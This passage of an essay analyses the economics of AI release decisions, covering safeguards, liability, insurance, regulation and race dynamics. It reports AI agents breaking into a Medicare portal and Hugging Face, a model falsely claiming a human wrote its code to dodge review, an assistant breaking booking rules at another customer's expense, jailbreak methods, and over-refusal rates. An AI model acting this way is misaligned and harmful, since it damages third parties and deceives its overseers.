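Commercial reasons may still have influenced the release date. Goldman notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public. Cost could also have delayed a general release, because Mythos Preview was more than twice as expensive as Fable 5. Even in June, Anthropic had so little spare capacity that it planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions after two weeks. The safeguards explain why the public got Fable 5 and not Mythos 5, but outsiders can't tell how much they affected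 the date. Without the safeguards, customers would probably have had to keep using Opus 4.8.

### The nineteen-day suspension

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared hostile users could get around the safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

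Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the simple time model, this was a failed release that took 19 days to redo. Anthropic might have avoided the failure by building the new classifier before launch, but it had no agreed standard to design for. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes Mark Pincus, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI: "it's hard to build when there's a moving target."

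Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same. A published scale would give developers a target they could plan for, as DO-178C does for Airbus. But Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned Axios that developers might game any benchmarks that regulators relied on.

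### What safeguards cost to run

Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered the fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects measurements by outside testers, most of which are higher.

| Source of the figure | What it covers | Share diverted or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ten tests | About 8% |
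| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These figures are compatible because they cover different kinds of work. Someone who writes marketing copy may never notice the classifiers, while a biologist may barely be able to use Fable 5. Anthropic also tells customers to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity, even though the model can help with routine tasks.

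When a classifier wrongly blocks a question, having an older model answer it greatly reduces the harm. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56% when they counted as failures. The fallback is still weaker than Fable 5. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Some of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since the classifiers mostly diverted scientific ones.

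Anthropic also began storing all requests and answers for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many conversations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to test the model on those terms. The classifier that ended the suspension also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Checking every exchange also takes computing power. Anthropic calls its classifiers constitutional because it trains them on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. In its first paper on them, published in January 2025, they raised the computing needed to run a model by 23.7% and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A version published a year later ran a light check on everything and a more thorough one only on suspicious exchanges. It added about 1% to the computing needed and refused 0.05% of ordinary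 traffic. Both versions concentrated on a narrow range of weapons topics. Fable 5's much higher rate is therefore due to how many subjects Anthropic decided to block, and doesn't mean the technique got worse.

Even a low error rate can be a problem for agents. Suppose an agent makes 200 harmless requests during a task and the classifier wrongly blocks one in 2,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one interruption is 1 − 0.9995^200, or nearly 10%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model could slow, pause or stop legitimate long-running tasks, including some unrelated to hacking.

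Customers complain about false alarms, which gives developers a reason to reduce them. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had updated Fable to address complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals. Customers are much less likely to notice when a classifier misses an attack on somebody else.

### OpenAI slows Astra

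OpenAI's delay of Astra in August 2026 is better evidence of a formal gate at work, because the company's written framework required it. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the company had the right safeguards.

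On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, with little human guidance. OpenAI planned to release the model generally soon, but to limit its most powerful hacking functions to trusted testers at first. Epoch AI included GPT-6 Astra in its October tests, so the slowdown delayed access by less than three months.

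Weak safeguards had already delayed training at OpenAI. During internal testing, two of its models took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI did not find out for a week. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks to add monitoring and isolate its test environments (Fortune, 2026). If it had added these safeguards earlier, it might have avoided both the attack and the pause.

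### Models that stay inside the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep such models in-house, sell narrower products based on them or stop training stronger ones. These are anonymous accounts of private debates, and some insiders think the problem is fixable.

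If the employees are right, alignment has become a commercial bottleneck, because a developer earns nothing from customers on a model it can't release. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model would bring in $1 billion a month. A technique that makes it safe to release two months sooner would then be worth $2 billion in revenue.

Fable 5's classifiers are unlikely to be enough for such models. They stop users from misusing a model, but these employees also worry about what a model might do by itself. A filter on users' requests would not have prevented a case listed in Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, in which the model, to avoid a second review, tried to claim that a person had written its code.

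Being able to use a model internally weakens a developer's incentive to solve the safety problems that block its release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily used the unreleased Model 2 for programming, agentic work and data generation. Anthropic described it as one of many experimental versions that it never meant to release, so safety problems may not have held it back. But its internal use shows that a model can be valuable to its developer without being sold.

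Releasing a model also lets rivals use it and learn from it. If that would cost the developer in the example $600 million a month in lost advantage, the benefit of release falls from $1 billion a month to $400 million, and the value of faster alignment falls from $2 billion to $800 million. The developer can meanwhile use the model to build its successor, which may be even harder to align.

Keeping a model in-house does not make it safe, as the attack on Hugging Face showed and Anthropic later acknowledged to Axios. It also means that outsiders learn less about the model. Anthropic made Mythos Preview available for wide internal use on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review, its first of that kind, and published a risk assessment six weeks later. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company missed a deadline in its own policy. The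 July version of the policy gives Anthropic 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

### Shorter tests

Developers can also reach a release date by testing less. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety team had about a week to test GPT-4o before a launch date the company had already chosen. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months.

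OpenAI attributed the shorter tests partly to automation. If automated tests produce the same evidence in less time, that could be a real saving, like the one Airbus hoped to get from proofs. But they can't replace two months of people testing a model in unexpected ways.

In 2024, Anthropic reported smaller lapses. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that staff would not rush them, but this also meant a model could improve for longer between checks.

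### METR's review of the evidence

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, while OpenAI was slowing Astra, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Two months later, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

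METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public report also led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

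Anthropic could release Fable 5 because it had tested classifiers to guard against misuse and no longer had to rely on what the model was unable to do. METR's review suggests that the company's case on misalignment still depended on its models' limits, and that case weakens as models become more capable. Fortune (2026) quotes Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, as saying that developers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Unless developers find more reliable methods, they will have to hold back stronger models or release them on weaker evidence.

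## Who pays when an AI model fails

A developer that releases a model on weak evidence does not always bear the losses when it fails. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), drew attention to an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user got what they wanted and the developer presumably lost nothing, but the other customer lost their place. The harm here was small, but larger harms to third parties weaken a developer's reason to check its models, because checking is worth the money only if the firm that pays for it also bears the losses from failure.

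### Four failures compared

| Failure | Time to put right | Cost to the firm | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division bug, 1994 | Seven months from discovery to a replacement offer for everyone | $475 million | A few wrong calculations |
| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | 20 months on the ground | $18.6 billion, by Boeing's estimate in January 2020 | 346 deaths and many cancelled flights |
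| AWS outage, 2025 | More than 15 hours | Repairs, and credits on customers' bills | Lost business for customers and their users |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | About five days | Staff time | Decisions that users made on flattering advice |

Intel and Boeing paid heavily, partly because others could force them to. IBM stopped shipping computers with the faulty Pentium. Airlines were large enough to demand compensation from Boeing, and regulators kept the aircraft grounded. Cloud customers have less power. AWS's standard terms offer credits against a customer's bill, so a shop that lost a day's sales in the outage could recover a small part of its AWS bill but none of the lost sales. ChatGPT's users got the previous version back after the faulty update.

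When a withdrawal delays a developer this little, releasing first and fixing later is faster. Suppose a developer can release an update now with a 30% chance of having to withdraw it, or check for two more weeks and lower the chance to 10%. By the simple time model, the extra checks prevent 0.32 failed releases on average, so they save time only if each failure delays the developer by more than 44 days. If a failure causes a five-day delay, as with GPT-4o, the 14 days of checks prevent less than two days of delay on average.

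Whether extra checks are worth doing can depend on whether other people's losses count. Suppose each day of delay costs the developer $1 million and each failed release does $100 million of harm to others. The extra checks cost the developer about $12.4 million, after allowing for the failures they prevent, and spare everyone else about $32 million. They are clearly worth doing overall, but a developer that counts only its own costs will skip them unless it has to pay for at least 39% of the harm. Customers, insurers, courts and regulators can each make it pay for some of that harm.

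### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was an internal agent, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

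1. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and copied public and non-public data.
2. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after searching through billions of training and evaluation runs.
3. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there read the message for almost 36 hours.
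4. On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email.

The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information, taken passwords or deleted anything. Researchers mostly use the portal for aggregate statistics. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) points out that Medicare as a whole is much more sensitive, since it manages health data for over 27 million people.

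The Australian public bore most of the cost. Services Australia's analysts worked through the night to confirm the flaw, and the government set up a task force, ordered a review of its own procedures and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. None of these people were OpenAI's customers in this matter, and they had no contract that would let them claim the money back from the company.

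OpenAI apologised for the Medicare hack, promised an Australian task force and offered to fund government work with credits from a $1 billion fund, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). If the credits buy OpenAI's own services, they cost the company less than their face value.

The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) reports that the company was also spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for other attacks by its agents. By early October it had warned more than 100 organisations and disclosed that agents had also entered a New South Wales government website. The search covers every such incident, so only part of its cost belongs to the Medicare breach. Even the full amount is small for OpenAI, which takes in $500,000 roughly every five minutes at its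 current revenue of about $50 billion a year.

It is hard to see any loss of sales from the breach. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after September, when the breach became public, but insiders mainly blame the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Forlini (2026) makes the same connection in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The breach may also have put off a few buyers, but nobody has shown that it did.

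The agent was not a product, so OpenAI had no release to withdraw. In the time model, the breach added almost nothing to R. A manager who cared only about the next release date would have had little reason to spend an extra week isolating the agent from the internet.

### Customers who can't judge quality

Customers could push developers to make models more reliable by paying more for reliable ones, but they would first have to be able to tell which ones are reliable. *The Market for "Lemons"*, a 1970 paper by the economist George Akerlof, describes what happens when buyers can't judge quality, using the example of lemons, which are used cars with hidden faults. Since buyers can't tell lemons from good cars, they won't pay the full price of a good car for either. Owners of good cars then keep them, and the market fills with lemons.

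The same could happen to AI agents. Suppose half the agents on sale are reliable and worth $100 a month to a buyer, while the other half are unreliable and worth $40. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70. If a reliable agent costs $80 a month to supply because its developer checks it thoroughly, the developer must lose money or stop checking. Once buyers realise only unreliable agents remain, they will pay no more than $40.

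Buyers soon notice whether an agent writes good code, but they can't easily tell how often it fails seriously if such failures are rare. If an agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below one in a thousand. The buyer can't distinguish a rate of one in two thousand from one in a million, so a developer will find it hard to charge extra for the safer agent.

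Recent evidence on what businesses buy is thin, but it fits this pattern. Willing (2026) writes in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that privacy and control over data are key requirements for large companies. In response, OpenAI has previewed a system that looks for risky activity without keeping customers' prompts or the model's replies. A buyer can write a promise like that into a contract. OpenAI's customers could also judge performance for themselves, and they seem to have noticed GPT-6.2's weaknesses quickly, since its revenue in November was 20% below what the company had hoped for.

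Sellers can escape the market for lemons by offering a guarantee, because it costs more to honour on a bad product than on a good one. Several AI developers promise to defend business customers against copyright claims, but their standard terms offer far less protection against ordinary mistakes by their models. A developer that offered to compensate customers for an agent's errors would give buyers information that no benchmark score provides, but it would also take on a risk that it can't yet measure.

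### What an audit would change

An independent auditor can look at things a customer can't, such as internal test results and records of past incidents. Software firms that pass a security audit can already show the same report to hundreds of customers, who no longer each have to investigate the firm themselves. If 200 companies would each spend two weeks testing an AI agent before buying it, one trusted audit could save most of that time. Customers would start using the agent sooner, even if its release date stayed the same.

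The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, promotes such audits for the most advanced AI developers but does not sell them. It has proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors have limited time and access, much like the outside testers developers invite today. At the highest, the evidence would be strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty, so auditors would need ways to detect a developer trying to deceive them.

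Access to unpublished evidence can change a reviewer's verdict, as it did when METR saw the examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public risk report. A customer who read only the public version would have been too confident.

In its 2025 assurance roadmap, the UK government judged that AI standards were too immature for it to certify products or accredit auditing firms. It chose instead to work towards professional certification for individual auditors, with an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This is slower than certifying models, but a certificate from someone who doesn't know how to test a model could mislead buyers more than having no certificate. Australia is also short of qualified auditors. The head of its computer society asked "Where are those people in the plan?" in response to the government's plan for independent assessments.

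An AI developer usually chooses and pays its own auditor and can hire another if the first is too strict, so auditors have an incentive to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to many risky mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them. A public body could reduce the problem by assigning auditors or by penalising those that miss obvious faults.

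A certificate also goes out of date, since a model may be updated or given new tools a week after its audit. Customers could then learn a lot from annual audits about the developer's procedures but little about the model they are using. More frequent audits would be more informative, but they would also delay each release unless auditors could work alongside the developer's testers.

### Insurance

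An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has reason to care about the quality of an audit. Suppose it offers a company $50 million of cover for $1 million a year, or for $500,000 if the company's AI agent passes a set of tests. The tests are then worth up to $500,000 a year to the company, even if none of its customers ask about them. Fire insurers used similar discounts to encourage factory owners to install sprinklers.

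Many insurers are instead moving AI out of their ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. When an insurer adds one to a company's general liability policy, it no longer pays for certain claims arising from generative AI. The business that used the model then usually bears the loss. The loss reaches the developer only if the business demands protection in its contract or buys a different model.

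Specialist insurers have begun selling cover for AI failures. In 2025, Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for AI that performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, for example, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and links its insurance to it. Companies that want the certificate must have their agents tested repeatedly for faults such as leaking data or inventing facts.

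AI insurance policies mostly protect businesses that use or sell AI products, and they work best for modest losses that are frequent enough for insurers to estimate. Insurers worry much more about a single fault that harms thousands of clients at once.

An insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, can expect to pay about $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will very rarely exceed $20 million, so the insurer can set aside that much and feel fairly safe. But if every client uses the same model and one bad update would harm them all, the insurer still pays $10 million a year on average, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Unless it has $1 billion available, it can't honestly offer the cover at the same price.

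### Lawsuits by US states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and dozens of private suits are under way.

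OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August, it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The courts have not yet decided whether the states' allegations are true.

The sums could be large enough to matter. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, deletion of user data, and limits on testing advanced models. If a court found 10,000 violations and imposed the maximum for each, the fines would total $500 million, or 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue. The same legal approach won $942 million from Meta. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports that the suits follow an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety.

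A large payment that arrives late may do little to change a release decision. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, when its products had already been in use for years. OpenAI replaces its main models every few months. By the time a court decides a case over one of them, the company may have retired the model, and some of the managers who approved it may have left.

The type of law matters too. Consumer protection law is largely about whether a company misled its customers. Iowa's attorney general, for example, accuses OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT is safe when it isn't. A developer could respond to such a suit by making its product safer, but it could also reduce the risk of another suit by promising less. Consumer protection law also gives little help to an outsider whose website an agent has attacked. However, Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking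 agents'* (2026) shows that the states are trying to bring agents into their cases.

The EU is making some compensation claims easier. Member countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People injured by a defective product can then claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, though courts may presume this when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove it. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. Only individuals can claim under it, so a government agency such as Services Australia could not.

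### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Some reformers would protect developers from certain lawsuits if the developers met safety standards set by an approved private body. California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this for personal injury and property damage. It has not become law.

Like the jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting, the trade would give developers a known target, so they could prepare the evidence while training a model. Today a developer may do years of careful work and still not know whether a jury will think it was enough.

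Protecting certified developers from lawsuits reduces what they pay when their models cause harm. If a certified model has a flaw that the standard doesn't mention, its developer has less reason to look for it, and the victim has less chance of compensation. If developers can also choose between competing certifiers, they may prefer the one with the weakest requirements. A more limited protection would treat a certificate as evidence of care that a victim could try to rebut. Developers would then still have a reason to look for dangers the standard doesn't cover.

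### What regulators can impose

The EU has the most extensive rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission can enforce these duties and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Separate duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to take effect in August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

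The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI earns in ten minutes. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, so developers can't be sure how long these duties will last. The federal government can still act without an AI law, as it did when export controls took Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, which probably cost Anthropic more than California's maximum fine would have.

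None of these rules gave Australia an easy case against OpenAI. Australian law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but a prosecutor generally has to prove intention or knowledge. The lawyer Blaine Hattie explains in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) that an AI agent can't have either because it has no legal personality. The prosecutor would have to prove the company's intention or knowledge instead, even though the company apparently neither ordered nor foresaw what the agent did. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still thinks Australia should prosecute. He argues that OpenAI could have prevented the attack simply by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet.

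The government's response may have more effect than a prosecution. On 10 November it announced a regulator that would enforce safety standards on every leading AI company operating in Australia, with financial penalties that it has not yet set. The standards would cover all stages of a model's development and use, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A rule that applied only to released models would not have covered the Medicare agent.

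Companies would also have to report incidents quickly and allow outside checks. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a government review that recommended considering a new offence. A developer would commit it if its model caused harm and the company had failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Prosecutors would no longer have to prove intent. The court would instead examine the company's precautions, so the company would defend itself with its records of tests and monitoring.

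Penalties should not discourage developers from looking for these incidents, because outsiders often depend on developers to find them. Services Australia, for example, learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. If a regulator fines companies for every incident they report, a company that searches hard will pay more than one that doesn't look. The regulator could avoid this by fining companies much less for incidents they report promptly than for incidents someone else discovers, and by penalising companies that keep no usable records.

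### Reputation and the fear of new rules

A large developer may act carefully even when no court or regulator can make it pay, because it has a valuable reputation, needs investors, and knows that a scandal could lead to stricter laws. OpenAI's search through its records supports this view. The company says it warns organisations when its models' activity exposes a possible weakness, even where it is unclear whether the information was meant to be private. It is doing this while preparing to sell shares to the public, although it could have stayed quiet and hoped that nobody would notice.

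The breach also had political consequences well beyond the cost of repairs. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the breach brought closer scrutiny of proposals for data centres, which developers need to run their models. One senator called for a halt to new data centres until the government had suitable AI rules. A six-month delay to a planned data centre could easily cost a developer more than the fines in California's law.

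Yet this pressure did not prevent the breach or produce a quick warning. After recording the incident, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Services Australia, and did so through a public inbox. It began its wider review only after its agents had attacked several platforms in July. Fear of bad publicity probably encourages companies to respond well once an incident is likely to come out, but it gives them less reason to look for incidents that might stay hidden.

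The threat of regulation is also weaker because rivals share the consequences. After the breach, executives from Microsoft, Anthropic and Google were due to appear before an Australian parliamentary committee alongside OpenAI's. Suppose a new law would cost each of four equally large companies $100 million. A company deciding whether to prevent the accident that would provoke the law counts its own $100 million and has no direct reason to count its rivals' $300 million. The industry as a whole therefore has a stronger interest in careful behaviour than any one company does, and shared standards are one way to act on that interest.

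### When the harm exceeds what a firm can pay

A firm can't pay more in damages than it owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the developer's assets are worth $1 trillion, its own expected loss is only $100 million a year, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. It would refuse to spend $300 million a year on safeguards that removed the risk, although they would prevent more than three times that much expected harm.

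Firms can learn little from experience about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Car insurers adjust their prices using data from thousands of accidents a year, and carmakers soon learn if their brakes fail. But by the rule of three, 20 years without a catastrophe would only show with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below about 15%, which doesn't rule out a chance of one in a hundred. The first failure could also ruin the firm, leaving it no opportunity to check more carefully next time.

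The victims would mostly be people who never chose the product, so they couldn't put pressure on the developer by cancelling a subscription. If a criminal started an epidemic with a model's help, the family of someone who died might have a claim, but they would have to trace the disease to the criminal and the criminal's success to the model. People in another country might have no practical way to sue.

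The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making developers pay some of this cost earlier. When a developer causes a small harm that could plausibly have been a disaster, courts would add damages to reflect the disaster it risked. For example, if an accident did $1 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion, the extra damages could be $100 million. The developer would then pay while it still had the money, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect its work. But nobody knows how to calculate the probability of disaster for an AI model, and each side would hire experts to argue for a different figure.

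Compulsory insurance could make more money available to victims. American nuclear power companies must each carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any company's plant, which gives them a reason to care about one another's safety. Together, the insurance and the fund provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the companies' liability at about that amount, so victims of a larger accident would depend on Congress for the rest.

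## When faster release raises the total risk

If assurance saves a developer two months on a release, the developer can start its next, more powerful model two months sooner. A firm that would pay for only part of the damage from a catastrophe has little reason to spend those months on extra caution. The total risk can then stay the same or rise, even though each model gets better checks than the one before.

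### Safer cars and faster drivers

People often respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the 1960s safety rules, which required seat belts and other protection in new cars. He used data from before the rules to predict how many people would have died without them, and the actual death rate was about the same. Fewer people died inside cars than he had predicted, but more pedestrians died, so the extra danger fell on people the seat belts didn't protect.

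Later studies mostly found a much weaker effect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared US states that made seat belts compulsory at different times. Deaths in cars fell, with no clear rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied NASCAR and found that drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, though not by enough to cancel the benefit. Racing drivers compete for a prize, so they are probably a better comparison for AI developers than commuters are.

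### A model of how fast to go

A small illustrative model shows when compensation is partial, complete or more than complete. A developer with a safety tool of quality q chooses a speed s. It puts weight b on the benefits of speed and loses ℓ if there is a disaster, where ℓ includes only the losses the developer itself bears.

Suppose the risk of disaster is s/q, and each doubling of speed adds the same benefit:

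```
payoff = b ln s − ℓs/q
```

Per unit of extra speed, the developer gains b/s and loses ℓ/q. The developer speeds up until the two are equal, at s = bq/ℓ. The risk is then s/q = b/ℓ, which doesn't depend on q. If the tool becomes twice as good, the developer goes twice as fast and the risk doesn't change.

Now suppose that benefits grow in proportion to speed and risk grows with its square:

```
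payoff = bs − ℓs²/(2q)
```

The developer again chooses s = bq/ℓ, but the risk is now b²q/(2ℓ²), so a tool that is twice as good doubles the risk. The table uses b = 1 and ℓ = 10, and compares the case where the developer chooses the speed freely with the case where speed is capped at 0.1.

| Tool quality q | Speed chosen freely | Risk s/q, free | Risk s/q, capped | Risk s²/(2q), free | Risk s²/(2q), capped |
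|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.125% |

With the cap, the developer can't turn a better tool into speed, so all of the improvement goes into lower risk.

Compensation can also be partial, as it seems to be on the roads. If the benefits of speed level off quickly, with a payoff of −b/s − ℓs/q, the chosen speed rises only with the square root of q. A tool four times as good then doubles the speed and halves the risk, whereas it would have cut the risk to a quarter if the speed had stayed the same.

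These formulas make sense only while the risk is well below 100%. If risk grows with the square of speed, the formula gives a risk of 100% at q = 200 and more than 100% beyond that, which is impossible. The model also leaves out what everyone else gains from speed. If a faster developer cures diseases sooner, an unchanged risk may be worth accepting, although the people who bear it may not be the ones who are cured.

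### Racing to the precipice

Rivals give a developer another reason to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

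A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between them. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The simplest case has n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works only with probability s. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

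```
s × e/μ = 1/n,   so   s = μ/(e × n)
```

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
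| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams, extra teams, and information about rivals' progress all make the race more dangerous here. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that this information can also make the race safer, because rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

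*Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include a safety tool, but one is easy to add. A tool that halves the lead a team gives up for each unit of safety has the same effect as doubling μ. When nobody's capability is known and enmity is 1, the tool lowers the risk from 50% to zero with two teams, and from 80% to 60% with five. Precautions that take away less of a team's lead therefore make this race safer, as supporters of a negative alignment tax would hope.

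### When a better safety tool is wasted

That hopeful result depends on the assumption that, given the same precautions, a more capable AI is no more dangerous than a less capable one. Robert Trager and four co-authors dropped that assumption in their safety-performance model, in which a firm can get more performance by accepting more risk. A safety breakthrough makes each level of performance safer, but it also makes higher levels more attractive.

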